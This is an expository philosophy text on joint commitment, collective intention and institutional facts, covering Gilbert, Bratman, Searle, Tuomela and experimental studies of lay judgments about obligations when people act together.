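Roth notes that established groups tolerate different amounts of dissent. A philosopher could consistently say that her department intends to hire someone and that she will do everything she can to persuade him not to come. But if two people plan to drive to Las Vegas and only one has a licence, the one with the licence can't sensibly say, "We intend to drive there, but I won't do the driving." Gilbert would probably say that the philosopher is violating a joint commitment. If her colleagues accept such lobbying as part of department life, they may have a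 background understanding that allows it.

### Members who came late or had no choice

Someone who joins a group may take on commitments she knows nothing about. Gilbert and Pilchman describe a group whose members have jointly committed themselves to believe, as a body, whatever their leader expresses belief in on certain occasions. If the leader says that eating meat is wrong, this becomes the group's belief, and even members who missed the announcement share the commitment. A new member who agreed to the same arrangement would presumably be committed to the leader's earlier pronouncements too.

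It is harder to say what binds a person who grew up in a group. A child whose parents take her to a church has not committed herself to its beliefs just by being there. But Gilbert allows people to express readiness gradually and without words, so years of joining in might eventually commit her. They might also show only that she was resigned to staying because she had nowhere else to go, and an observer may not be able to tell the difference.

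Gilbert's account doesn't require good alternatives, since even Ben's agreement at gunpoint counts. The political philosopher A. J. Simmons argues, by contrast, that people whose only other option is to emigrate can't genuinely agree to accept the burdens of citizenship. If he is right, many apparent commitments to large groups don't exist. On Gilbert's account they may exist, but they are little evidence of whether the members would have chosen them freely.

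### When everyone has privately changed their mind

Ned and Olive are still jointly committed to reaching the top of the hill even if both have secretly decided to turn back. We can accept this and still ask whether reaching the top is their collective will.

Gilbert and Pilchman distinguish a group's will from its beliefs. In one example, a professor remarks late in a long department meeting that it has gone on long enough, and the others murmur in agreement. The department now has a collective belief without having resolved to have one. Earlier in the meeting, during a discussion of low morale, a professor had said that they needed to believe, collectively, that theirs was one of the best departments in the world, and the others had agreed. Gilbert and Pilchman count this as a resolution of the group, and so as its will.

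By this standard, a group's will depends on what its members resolved together, not on whether they still support it. Ned and Olive's plan would presumably count as their will. One reason to accept this standard is that two people can't give up a shared plan in private, as one person can change her mind. They can only do it through what they say and do to each other, and neither Ned nor Olive has said anything yet.

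However, the plan survives only because each of them thinks the other wants to go on. If Ned admits that he wants to stop, Olive will say that she does too, and they will cancel the plan at once. By contrast, the three travellers who used the premise-based procedure could all announce that they oppose taking the train and still take it, because each accepts the procedure that led to the decision.

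We therefore have good reason to call a commitment the group's will, even if nobody likes it, when the members would keep it if they all knew what the others privately thought of it. Otherwise, it is better described as an obligation that nobody has yet cancelled. To find out whether to wait at the top of the hill, Pam would probably have to ask Ned and Olive separately, since each has so far kept quiet in front of the other.

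## What experiments show about obligations in joint action

Gilbert thinks Ned and Olive still share an intention to reach the top of the hill after Ned changes his mind, and Bratman thinks they don't. Both rely partly on what seems right to them. Gilbert describes her evidence as "informal observation including self-observation". Other researchers have since put such examples to people with no stake in the debate.

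### Leaving without a word

*Normativity in joint action* (Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, 2019) reported six online studies of American adults. Each participant read one version of a short story and answered on a scale from 0 to 6. The versions differed in how strongly they suggested that the characters were acting together or, in the lift study, that one was rebuking the other.

| Story | Participants | Question | Median answers |
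| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alexander passes Will, who is pushing his broken-down car | 153 | Should Alexander tell Will he is leaving? | 0 if he just walks past, 4 if he helps for a few seconds, 3.5 if he offers to help and pushes for many minutes |
| The same | 152 | May Will call out "Hey, where are you going?" | 1 if Alexander walks past, 3 if he helps for a few seconds |
| Two people walk down Fifth Avenue until one turns off | 160 | Does the other have the right to call him out? | 0 if they were only side by side, 1 if they were chatting |
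| The same | 171 | Should he say he is leaving? | Much higher if they were chatting |
| Two men walk out of a lift, the shorter one in front | 161 | Were they acting together? | 4 if the shorter man glances back or says "hurry up", lower if he does neither |
| Two people take money from a cash machine and one walks off | 101 | Should he say he is leaving? | 0 if each is grabbing notes from a faulty machine, 5 if they are breaking into it together |

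Participants expected Alexander to say something even if he had pushed the car for only a few seconds. They did not think he had much of an obligation to help in the first place, so his duty to tell Will doesn't seem to come from a general duty to help people in trouble. They were less sure that Will could call out to him, perhaps because it seems ungrateful to rebuke someone who has just helped you.

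Gomez-Lavin and Rachar conclude that the studies favour "normativist" views such as Gilbert's, on which people who act together always have obligations to each other. But the studies show only that people associate acting together with having obligations. Bratman expects that too, since people who act together usually encourage each other to rely on them. Some answers were also higher than in the comparison version but still low. For example, the median for the right to call out a walking companion was 1 out of 6, which is close to no right at all.

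Bratman uses the walk down Fifth Avenue as an example of acting together without obligation, so Gomez-Lavin and Rachar count the result against him. However, he wrote that it would be strained to insist that either walker needs the other's *permission* to leave, and a duty to say goodbye is compatible with that.

### Giving notice and asking permission

A follow-up paper, *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action* (Gomez-Lavin and Rachar 2021), asked about permission directly. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar told 214 American adults the Fifth Avenue story and asked whether the person who turned off the avenue had to seek permission. The median answer was 0 both when the two had only walked side by side and when they had chatted, 1 when they had chatted and laughed, and 3 when they had promised to walk together. In a second study, 192 people read the version with chatting. The median answer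 was 5 for a duty to give notice and 1 for a duty to ask permission.

In the second study, people who answered the question about permission first gave a median rating of 2 for how far the walkers were acting together, compared with 4 in every other group. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar think that asking about a bond the walkers lacked made the walkers seem more separate. If so, judgments about how far people are acting together are easy to influence.

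Gomez-Lavin and Rachar conclude that the duty to ask permission comes from promising rather than from acting together, which contradicts Gilbert's concurrence condition. But Gilbert allows for special background understandings, and she says that in her own example of Patty and Fred, who run into each other on Fifth Avenue, Patty can stop when she wants. That example is almost the same as the story Gomez-Lavin and Rachar used. The case of Queenie and Rom, who set out for the shops together, would be a fairer test.

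Gilbert counts a chance walk as acting together, so if she uses this defence and agrees that the walkers can leave at will, she also agrees with Bratman that people can act together without needing permission to stop. She would have to say that the walkers' joint commitment lasts only as long as both want to walk.

The philosopher Guido Löhr objected that participants judged whether the walker "should" give notice but whether he "has to" seek permission. People can think that someone should vote without thinking that he has to. In *Response to Löhr*, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2023) therefore asked 101 new participants whether the walker "should" seek permission. The average answer was 0.89, compared with 1.48 under the old wording, for the walkers who chatted, and 3.42, compared with 2.59, for those who had promised. Neither difference was statistically significant.

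The comparison is imperfect, because Gomez-Lavin and Rachar recruited the two samples separately instead of assigning people to a wording at random. Still, if Löhr's objection were right, "should" would probably have raised the score for the walkers who chatted, but the score was slightly lower with that wording. The wording probably doesn't explain why people expect notice but not permission.

Löhr also suggested that people might need permission that the other person is obliged to grant, as when a pupil asks to go to the toilet, and that participants might then overlook the need for it. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar answer that a pupil who leaves without asking because he knows the teacher would say yes has still broken the rule, and that most people can see this.

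Another of Löhr's objections is harder to answer. If José can end his obligation to Marta by announcing that he is going home, it is hard to see how he was ever obligated to keep walking. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar reply that a duty to give notice is still an obligation between people who act together. Such a duty may satisfy their definition of normativism, but it doesn't give Marta the claim on José's next steps that Gilbert describes. The results fit Roth's view at least as well, since he thinks a participant can sometimes leave without permission but that the others can challenge her, which they can hardly do if she slips away.

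### Ned and Olive put to the test

Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, tested Gilbert's hill-walking example in three preregistered experiments, the first two of which used three versions of the story. In the plain version, Ned and Olive have planned to climb to the top, and Olive tells Pam, "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill." In the second, she says the same thing although both have secretly decided to go only halfway. In the third, they never had a joint plan. Olive has privately given up on reaching the top before she comes across Ned resting on the path, but she still says "our intention".

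The second experiment changed Olive's words to "We will walk to the top of the hill", in case talk of intentions sounded odd. The third used a tennis match, because either hiker could have gone on alone but a tennis player needs an opponent. Roz tells a friend, "We are playing a 5-set match," although she and Dan have each secretly decided to stop after the second set. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

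| Experiment | Claim | Plain version | Both have secretly given up | No joint plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (92 people) | Olive's statement is accurate | 4.56 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| | They have a commitment | 4.08 | 2.43 | 2.89 |
| 2 (91 people) | Olive's statement is accurate | 4.50 | 2.44 | 2.71 |
| | They have a commitment | 4.19 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| 3 (63 people) | Roz's statement is accurate | 3.88 | 3.47 | Not included |
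| | They have a commitment | 3.70 | 2.83 | Not included |

On Gilbert's account, the first two versions should get similar answers, because secret changes of mind do not cancel a joint commitment. In both hiking experiments, however, participants treated the hikers who had given up much like people who had never had a joint plan. Michael and Butterfill conclude that they found no difference between those two versions. (The online text gives a test statistic of 7 for the comparison of 2.43 with 2.86. This is probably a misprint, since the reported effect size of 0.32 implies a value of about 1.2 in groups of this size.)

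The tennis result fits Gilbert's account better, because agreement with Roz's statement did not fall significantly. But "We are playing a 5-set match" could describe the kind of match the players had started, whether or not they meant to finish it. Participants did think the players were less committed once both had decided to stop.

Gilbert could make two replies. The first is that participants may have rated Olive's statement lower because it was misleading, since she tells Pam that they intend to reach the top when she knows she doesn't intend to herself. This wouldn't explain why participants also thought the hikers were less committed. The second is that both hikers had given up in the experiment, whereas only Ned had in Gilbert's original story. Michael and Butterfill accept that Gilbert may still be right that one person can't cancel a shared intention alone. But she needs the version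 where both give up to support her claim that people can share an intention that none of them personally has.

Michael and Butterfill also asked whether the characters had an obligation to finish. Participants' answers hardly differed between versions, even though they saw much more commitment in the plain version. Participants who saw more of an obligation also didn't tend to see more of a shared intention, as they should if one entails the other. Michael and Butterfill suspect that "obligation" sounded too strong for a casual walk or game.

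### Thieves and friends

Bratman would call a robber's demand for his partner's help bluff, like the pillager's. In the 2019 study of the cash machine, participants thought that the robber who walked off should have told his partner, but the people acting together were also the ones doing something worse. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2024), in *Collective Action, Morality and Friendship*, separated the two by adding stories in which people return the money to the bank. They asked 326 American adults whether the person who left should have said so. The median answers, again out of 6, were:

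| | Not acting together | Acting together | Acting together after a promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the money | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Returning the money | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Gomez-Lavin and Rachar conclude that people see obligations in both kinds of joint action, and perhaps stronger ones between thieves. The first row supports this, but without a promise, the difference between 1 and 2 in the second row was not statistically significant. Something other than immorality may also explain the contrast. The thieves seem to have planned their crime, while the honest pair respond to a machine that suddenly starts dispensing money. A thief whose partner disappears also has more to lose.

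The case of the thieves also provides some evidence for a duty to ask permission. The median rating for this duty was 2 out of 6 when they were robbing the machine together, significantly higher than the median of 0 when people were separately grabbing loose notes. For the honest pair, the median was no higher than 1 and not reliably above that for the comparison version. Gilbert might expect this difference between the pairs if planned activities bind people more tightly than chance ones, although a rating of 2 is still low.

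Someone who shares Bratman's view can explain much of this without assuming a duty to help with the robbery. *Two kinds of failure in joint action* distinguishes failing to do one's part from failing to respect one's collaborators. A thief may owe his partner no help with the crowbar but still treat him with contempt by leaving him to be caught. The study's questions were about whether the thief should give notice or seek permission, not whether he should finish the robbery.

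In the other half of the 2024 paper, 436 people imagined *themselves* walking down Fifth Avenue with a stranger or a friend. If they chatted, the median rating of the duty to give notice was 5 in both cases. If they only walked side by side, it was 0 for a stranger but 4.5 for a friend. The rating for friends fell to 1 or 2 only when the story made clear that they hadn't noticed each other. Friendship thus seems to have more effect on whether people think two walkers are together than on what they think the walkers then owe each other.

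### India and the United Kingdom

Most of these participants were American, and people elsewhere may think about obligation differently. *The Sense of Commitment in Joint Action* (Michael, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments in which people in India and the United Kingdom watched videos of two people contributing to a joint task. The two groups did not differ consistently in how long they said they would keep going. But the Indian participants were far more likely to think there was an obligation to keep going, about ten times as likely according to a later paper also led by John Michael.

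One explanation is that people in both countries feel a similar pull to continue but describe it differently. Another is that the Indian participants were applying a more general duty to help, in which case joint action may have had little to do with the difference. LibreTexts' *Cultural Issues In Helping* describes a 1990 study in which people in India were more likely than Americans to believe that people are obliged to help others. Either way, a researcher who had surveyed only one country could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether joint action always seems to create obligations.

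The later paper, *Experiencing coordination and commitment in joint action* (Michael, Kabrel and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of what people mean when they reject the word "obligation". Interviewers showed eight Ukrainians and seven Italians a video of a man clearing a pile of sand. The sand blocks a stranger's way, and the stranger starts to help. In one version, the two work separately. In the other, they form a chain and pass a bucket along it.

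Many interviewees said they would help for longer in the chain but firmly denied that the helper had an obligation, which one Italian called "too legal". They still objected to his walking off in silence. One Ukrainian said she was more annoyed that he didn't say goodbye than that he left. The interviewees were few and knew the interviewers, so the interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are. The answers do suggest that people who reject the word "obligation" may still think it is wrong to leave without saying anything.

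### Young children and great apes

In *Should I stay or should I go?*, three-year-olds also responded actively when a partner abandoned a joint activity to do something else, but they responded in much the same way whatever the partner's reason. Some released the partner, even though they then could not finish the activity themselves.

The children who did this seem to have given the agreement that Gilbert's concurrence condition requires. But a child can also let a partner go because she sees he wants to leave, without thinking he needs her permission. To tell these apart, researchers could compare how children treat a partner who asks first with how they treat one who only announces he is going.

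*Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes* distinguishes joint commitment as a *product*, a feeling of obligation to a partner, from joint commitment as a *process*. The evidence that apes engage in the process is better. Chimpanzees and bonobos use gestures and other signals to begin and end grooming and other joint activities. These signals resemble the greetings and goodbyes that people expect from each other. But an ape could signal before leaving just to avoid trouble, and researchers disagree about whether apes feel obligated at all.

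Chimpanzees in the Taï Forest in Ivory Coast also hunt in groups, and Kaufmann's *Evolutionarily primitive social entities* (2026) argues that they share intentions in roughly Bratman's sense. Before a hunt, one chimpanzee might expect to drive the prey towards another, so that their plans mesh. The psychologists Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello think such hunts involve only complex coordination. Kaufmann accepts that it is controversial whether the hunters collaborate or just pursue the same monkey at the same time.

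If Kaufmann is right and the hunters owe each other nothing, they act together without a joint commitment. Gilbert could reply that such hunting is not acting together in her sense. The hunts would then not be a counterexample, but she would need to explain what joint commitment adds to a coordinated hunt.

### What lay judgments can establish

Many of these studies measure a "sense of commitment", which *The Compass of Commitment* treats as a disposition to keep going in a joint activity despite distractions. Gilbert's joint commitment, by contrast, is supposed to bind people whether or not they feel like continuing.

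Survey answers cannot show that people are bound in this way either. Rachar (2021), in *Quasi-Psychologism about Collective Intention*, points out that people do not acquire obligations just because study participants think they do. He thinks such studies can show whether a philosopher has described actual practices correctly, but that showing whether the practices are justified takes further argument.

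The experimental results carry different weight for Bratman and Gilbert. Bratman treats everyday talk as a useful but fallible guide, and he defends his conditions mainly by what they explain about planning and coordination. If most people think that two companions on a walk owe each other notice before leaving, he can look for a moral reason for that obligation. Gilbert says that people who share an intention *understand* that they have the obligations she describes, and that these obligations come from what a shared intention is. Evidence that people lack this understanding therefore counts directly against her account.

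She can reply that people may understand the connection without being able to report it, especially in a questionnaire that uses "commitment" and "obligation" in their ordinary senses. Michael and Butterfill accept that less direct measures might give different results. This could matter, because in the sandpile interviews people who denied that there was an obligation still said they would be annoyed. But the annoyance was strongest when the helper left without saying goodbye, and one Italian said it would be fine for him to go if he explained, so if the annoyance reveals an unspoken rule, the rule is about giving notice.

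Michael and Butterfill also suggest that Gilbert could drop the claim that participants understand their obligations. The surveys would then count less against her account, but her argument would be weaker. Her main evidence that José owes it to Marta to finish the walk is that both of them would think a rebuke appropriate. If people don't generally think they have such obligations, she needs another reason to think they do.

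## Collective acceptance and the making of institutional facts

If José owes it to Marta to keep walking, it is because of something the two of them did. Other duties come with a position. Whoever is president of the United States has to give a State of the Union message every year and can veto legislation. This duty and this power exist only while people recognise somebody as president. In his theory of institutions, John Searle tries to explain how recognising a person or thing can have such effects.

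### Status functions

A pocket knife cuts because of its shape and hardness, but the physical properties of a twenty-dollar bill don't explain why a shopkeeper will exchange a meal for it. Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, says the bill has a status function. This is a function that a person or thing can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status, such as being money or president.

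Status functions bring rights and duties, which Searle calls deontic powers. Someone who recognises a duty has a reason to act that doesn't depend on what she feels like doing. For example, Searle had promised to give a lecture in Milan, so he had a reason to give it even if he wanted to go to a museum that day.

In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) expresses the rules behind status functions with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". In the United States (C), for example, a note counts as money (Y) if it comes from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (X). A person who has won the election and taken the oath (X) counts as president (Y) under the American constitution (C). Searle calls these rules constitutive because they create the activity they govern, as the rules of chess do. A regulative rule, such as "drive on the right", governs an activity that could exist without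 the rule.

### How the formulas stack

Whatever counts as Y at one level can be the X at the next. In Searle's example, certain noises count as an English sentence, the sentence counts as a promise, the promise counts as a contract, and the contract counts as getting married. A club that elects its president by voice vote could have rules like these:

| X | counts as Y | in context C |
| --- | --- | --- |
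| The sound "aye" | A vote for the candidate | When a member makes it after the chair calls for votes |
| More ayes than noes | The candidate's election | At a meeting the club has properly called |
| The elected candidate | The president | Until the next annual meeting |
| The president's signature | The club's agreement | On contracts the rules allow the president to sign |

When some institutional facts rest on others, a mistake about one affects all those that depend on it. At an English working men's club whose election went to court, raised hands did not count as votes, so the club had no validly elected president.

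Some status functions aren't assigned to an existing object or person, so the formula "X counts as Y" has no X. Most money is now only a record on a bank's computer, and people don't found a corporation by giving a building or a group of people a new status. People can also create a status without a rule. If they agree not to decide anything until Sally arrives, they are already treating her as the boss.

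Searle came to think that all institutional facts begin with declarations, which make something true by representing it as true. For example, a chairperson ends a meeting by saying "The meeting is adjourned." A declaration doesn't have to be explicit. People keep a status in existence by continuing to represent someone or something as having it. Introducing the president to Congress as the president, for example, helps maintain that person's status.

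### Cooperating and going along

In 1995, Searle thought that people accept institutions through the same primitive we-intentions that football players have when they carry out a pass play. He pointed out that even two prizefighters cooperate in having a fight, unlike a man who attacks someone in an alley. Many critics objected to his account of institutions. It is odd to suppose that everyone who spends dollars is cooperating to keep the dollar in existence. *Institutions without actions* argues that Searle had taken an analysis of joint actions such as pushing a car and applied it to assigning a status, which is a very different act.

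In his 2010 book *Making the Social World*, Searle required only collective recognition for institutional facts. A buyer and a seller cooperate when they trade, but they don't have to cooperate in maintaining money as an institution. They only need to recognise it and believe that others do too. So for institutions, Searle gave up his claim that a collective attitude can't consist of individual attitudes and beliefs about other people. This recognition is close to what List calls a common attitude, which doesn't require a group agent.

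The weaker requirement allows for people who dislike an institution or don't care about it. Someone may think central banks are a fraud and still take her wages in dollars. A voter who can't stand the president can still recognise him as the president.

This is more realistic, but it makes the duties harder to explain. Everyone in a district may recognise that a gunman controls the road, and know that the others recognise it, without having a duty to stop for him. Searle could reply that people recognise the president's *right* to veto a law, not just his ability to block it. Gilbert and Tuomela could object that people who each believe in a right, and know that others believe in it, haven't yet bound themselves to respect it.

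It can also be hard to tell recognition from fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* notes that people may obey an authority because they think it has a moral right to be obeyed, because they fear punishment, or both. Searle says that the Soviet empire collapsed in 1989 when people no longer accepted its system of status functions, and that dictators who look all-powerful from outside are usually desperately insecure. Their subjects' obedience evidently doesn't reassure them, so outsiders should be at least as cautious about taking it as a sign of recognition.

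### Tuomela's stronger requirement

In *Collective acceptance, social institutions, and social reality*, Tuomela requires more than recognition. He holds that people normally have to accept an institution in the we-mode, with a collective commitment to what they have accepted.

He gives the example of squirrel pelts, which on his view could become money only through collective acceptance. The pelts are money for the group because its members hold them to be money, and they would no longer be money if the members stopped doing so.

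Searle also thinks that institutions need continuing support, but he and Tuomela differ over how much each person has to contribute. A trader who takes pelts only because she expects the next trader to take them recognises them as money in Searle's later sense, but she hasn't accepted them in the we-mode. Tuomela can allow for a few such traders, since he describes only the standard case, but a market made up entirely of them would be harder for him to explain.

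The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if people use pelts as a medium of exchange, the pelts are already money and no further acceptance is necessary. Tuomela could answer that use doesn't explain why a creditor has to accept pelts as settling a debt. That seems right, but people could trade in pelts for years before anyone had such a duty.

The encyclopedia makes a similar point about surgeons. A skilled surgeon could transplant hearts full-time in a country where transplants are illegal and few people regard her as a surgeon. Acceptance might give her the right to operate and charge for it, but she can operate without that right. Collective acceptance explains more about presidents than about surgeons, because a president can't veto anything unless people accept the office.

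### Facts that nobody has noticed

Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, cites the philosopher Amie Thomasson's point that an economy can be in recession even if nobody has the concept of a recession. This challenges the view that social facts exist only because people accept them, since on that view nobody could discover a social fact that everyone had overlooked. Searle replied in 2010 that recessions are "systematic fallouts" of facts that people do accept. Khalidi finds it plausible that recessions require something like money, but he considers it an open question whether every unnoticed social fact depends on accepted ones in this way. Racism, for example, could exist before anyone had formed the idea of it.

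Khalidi sorts social categories by asking two questions:

| Examples | Do people need to have attitudes involving the category? | Do they need to regard each case as belonging to it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recession, racism | No | No |
| Money, war | Yes | No |
| Permanent resident, prime minister | Yes | Yes |

Searle accepted the second row's answers for money. A ten-dollar bill that falls straight from the printing press into a crack in the floorboards is still money, even though nobody has ever thought about it. But he treated war differently, saying that if a cocktail party in Paris got out of hand and killed more people than the Battle of Austerlitz, it would still be a party and not a war, because nobody thought it was a war. Khalidi thinks that a border skirmish could grow into a war before anyone called it one, and that the guests in Paris could all be wrong about whether they were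 at a party.

In the third row, particular people's attitudes matter more than everyone's. Khalidi says that officials' decision on an application for permanent residence usually settles the applicant's status, even if they wrongly believe that she has a criminal record. The working men's club shows that offices don't always work like this, because it was not enough that its members treated someone as president. The judges' attitudes don't seem to have settled the matter either, since the judges were asking whether the election had met the club's rules, not choosing whom to treat as president.

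Searle thinks human rights are also status functions, which people assign to human beings just for being human. This seems to imply that in a world where nobody recognised a right not to be tortured, prisoners wouldn't have one. Searle could say that people there would still have good reason to recognise the right, since he thinks an account of human nature and of what is valuable can justify human rights. Many people would reply that the prisoners would have the right anyway, and that guards who tortured them would be violating it.

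### Setting up a rule and satisfying it

Epstein's distinction between anchors and grounds helps explain why the bill under the floorboards is money. People's acceptance may help to anchor the rule about which bills are dollars, but this bill satisfies the rule because the Bureau printed it. Neither depends on anyone's attitude towards this particular bill. By accepting a general rule, people can therefore give a status to things they have never considered, and they may not like all the results.

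Acceptance may not be the only way to set up a rule. In *How Many Kinds of Glue Hold the Social World Together?*, Epstein (2014) lists several proposals about how new social kinds arise. Searle says they arise when people accept a constitutive rule. Other philosophers appeal to processes of reproduction, or to a creator's intentions and later intentional copying. Epstein argues that no single method accounts for every case.

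Suppose a village holds its market on Thursdays because each generation has copied the one before. An outsider might conclude that the villagers chose Thursday, although none of them ever considered another day.

### Rules that people have an incentive to follow

The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala explain institutions without requiring collective acceptance at all. Hindriks and Guala (2015), in *Institutions, rules, and equilibria*, describe institutions as "rules-in-equilibrium", which are rules that people have an incentive to follow as long as others follow them. They use a simplified example of property, which we can illustrate with two herders who both want the same pasture:

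| | The other uses it | The other keeps off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You use it | 0 each, because you fight | You get 2, the other gets 1 |
| You keep off | You get 1, the other gets 2 | 1 each |

If each herder decided by tossing a coin, each would average 1. Suppose instead that both follow the rule "use the pasture if you got there first, and otherwise keep off". The first to arrive gets 2 and the other gets 1, so each averages 1.5 if they are equally likely to arrive first. Neither can gain by breaking the rule alone, since the latecomer would get 0 instead of 1 and the first arrival would get 1 instead of 2. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because both herders base their choices on the same event.

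The herders might start calling whoever arrives first the "owner". They would then have a constitutive rule, that the first arrival counts as the owner, and a regulative rule, that owners use the land and others keep off. Together, these rules prescribe what the herders were already doing. In *A Unified Social Ontology*, Guala and Hindriks (2014) conclude that constitutive rules are not fundamental, since we can derive them from regulative rules by introducing a new term.

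Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, replies that this leaves out the most important part of property. Under the herders' rule, the first arrival is supposed to use the pasture, whereas an owner has a *right* to use it and can leave it empty. Searle adds that, legal enforcement aside, his only reason to drive on the right in the United States is that everyone else does, whereas he has to keep his promises even if most people break theirs.

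His example of promising is a good one, because incentives might explain why people usually keep their promises, but they don't show that anyone owes it to someone else to keep them. Hindriks and Guala don't claim to have a complete account of obligation. In *Understanding institutions*, their reply to Searle and other critics, they say that a satisfactory account of institutions must be compatible with different theories of how norms can override selfish desires.

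Searle's other main argument is weaker. He says that people recognise property rights all over the world, even where ownership is massively unjust and no longer to everyone's advantage. But an equilibrium requires only that nobody can do better by changing alone, so it doesn't have to benefit everyone. A landless labourer might gain a great deal if everyone stopped respecting the landowner's title, but she could end up in prison if only she stopped.

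### Accepting a rule and wanting its results

The labourer's case shows how little compliance may reveal about what people want. Everyone in a country might prefer to drive on the left, yet each driver would still keep to the right as long as the others did. Even a free choice between institutions can be hard to interpret. Suppose traders in a border town can use either of two currencies and nearly all use the same one. They may think it is the better currency, or each may just expect the others to accept it.

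Acceptance is better evidence of what people want when they have supported a rule they could have rejected with little harm to themselves. Even then, it is evidence that they want the rule, not everything the rule produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that all genuine voters in a presidential election aim for whoever gets the most votes to take office, but only some of them aim for Barack Obama to take office.

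Accepting an office-holder's authority doesn't mean endorsing the decisions made with it. A shopper who pays in dollars hasn't endorsed the central bank's latest decision on interest rates. Someone who voted against the president may obey a law he has signed because she accepts that he had the power to sign it, and still campaign to repeal it because she thinks it is a bad law. An outsider would have to ask people about the law itself to find out whether they supported it.

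## Authority, operative members and large organisations

People who accept an office-holder's authority let that person decide some things for them, and large organisations make most of their decisions this way. Suppose the nine directors of a delivery firm with 10,000 employees conclude that electric vans will soon be cheaper to run than diesel ones, and decide to replace the fleet. A newspaper could report that the firm believes electric vans will be cheaper and intends to switch. But most of the drivers haven't heard about the decision, and some of the mechanics would think it a mistake. The firm's rules give the directors the power to decide, but that doesn't explain why a view nine people accept is the firm's view and not just the board's.

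### Tuomela's operative members

Raimo Tuomela called his account positional because it depends on the positions people hold in a group. His *Group beliefs* (1992) describes how members or their representatives can commit the whole group to a view by accepting it. Members whose acceptance has this effect are called operative members. In a company, these might be the directors, while people on the assembly line or in the credit department are non-operative.

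The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the analysis in full. In given social and normative circumstances, a group believes something if and only if it has operative members such that:

1. Acting in their positions and using the group's system of authority, they intentionally and jointly accept the claim as the group's view, and because of this they ought to go on accepting it.
2. They mutually believe that they have done this.
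3. As a result, fully fledged and adequately informed non-operative members tend to accept the claim tacitly, as members of the group, or at least ought to.
4. The members of the group mutually believe that the third condition holds.

The circumstances include the written and informal rules that make some members operative. Without these rules, nothing would distinguish the nine directors from nine drivers who reached the same conclusion. The directors also don't have to be personally convinced. A director may privately think it would be wrong to dismiss thousands of workers and still accept the opposite view as a basis for her actions as a director. Tuomela called this a positional belief, though he thought it was, strictly speaking, a kind of acceptance.

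Suppose every employee below the board thinks that diesel will stay cheaper. Because the third clause includes the words "or at least ought to", the firm could still believe the opposite, provided that the employees ought to accept the directors' view at work. Their contracts might explain why they ought to. But a mechanic who had no say in choosing the directors may wonder why they count as *her* representatives, and the analysis takes the system of authority for granted.

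The third clause covers only adequately informed members, so it allows for members who don't know about the decision. The fourth clause is harder to satisfy. Suppose the directors keep their conclusion secret while they negotiate with a manufacturer. A driver who has never thought about the cost of electric vans can't have a belief about whether informed colleagues ought to accept the directors' view of it. On a strict reading, the analysis implies that the firm doesn't yet believe electric vans will be cheaper, although it is already negotiating on that basis. Tuomela could require only a general belief that employees ought to accept whatever the board decides. This seems a sensible repair, but then most members need have no attitude towards the particular thing their group believes.

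The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen objects that the first clause is circular, because accepting something "as the group's view" seems to mean accepting it as what the group believes. This is less of a problem in a firm than in a circle of friends. The firm's rules set out what the directors must do to adopt a view, so an outsider could identify the act without already understanding group belief.

### Gilbert's board and its convention

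Tuomela objected that Gilbert's account suits reading clubs and informal committees but not companies. IBM can believe that its profits have fallen without every worker on the assembly line expressing readiness to believe this as a body. Gilbert suggests extending her account by treating the board as the plural subject. The directors jointly commit themselves to a belief, and a convention makes it count as the company's. This is consistent with her later description of joint commitment as the core of our idea of group belief, since she allows other cases that extend it.

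Since Gilbert also explains conventions through joint commitment, we have to ask who is party to the commitment behind this one. If all 10,000 employees are, each of them must have openly expressed readiness to let the board's beliefs count as the firm's. They might do this by signing a contract, much as Jane let Tom choose their holiday. But a driver who signs a contract makes an agreement with the firm, not with 9,999 colleagues. Gilbert's account would also imply that if a mechanic tells a customer diesel will always be cheaper, without adding "personally", colleagues she has never met have the standing to rebuke her. Her manager may well have that standing, but it is hard to believe a clerk in another city does.

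Gilbert could instead say that only the directors and senior managers are party to the convention. This is much easier to believe, because they deal with each other regularly and would object if one of them contradicted the board in public. But then the drivers have no part in the firm's belief, and the firm is no longer a plural subject made up of everyone who works there.

### Acting through a proxy

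A group sometimes acts through a person or another group that may not belong to it, and what they do counts as its own action. In the examples Ludwig (2017) gives in *Proxy Agency*, an organisation makes an announcement through a spokesperson, a corporation files for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers, and the United States enters a treaty when the Senate ratifies it.

A proxy needs authorisation, and some acts can't be authorised. *Proxy Responsibility* discusses someone who orders Brian to kill Scott. If Brian obeys, the person who gave the order hasn't killed Scott by proxy, because nobody can authorise another person to commit a crime. A driver who tells a reporter that his firm is going electric hasn't announced this for the firm, even if he is right, because announcing its decisions isn't part of his job.

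Ludwig uses proxies to extend his analysis of "we" sentences to institutions. He takes "The Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that segregation was constitutional" to mean that there was a ruling of which each justice at the time, and nobody else, was an agent. If a company makes an announcement through a spokesperson, its members are the agents of the announcement, because the announcement depends on their having authorised her.

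In a review of Ludwig's *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, Bratman points out some odd results of Ludwig's account. A spokesperson who isn't a member of the group isn't among the agents of the announcement she makes. Ludwig also takes a corporation's members to be its shareholders. If so, the delivery firm's chief executive could plan the whole change to electric vans without being among the agents of the change, because she owns no shares. A man who bought ten shares last week and ignores the firm's letters would be among them, as long as he accepts the rules that come with owning shares.

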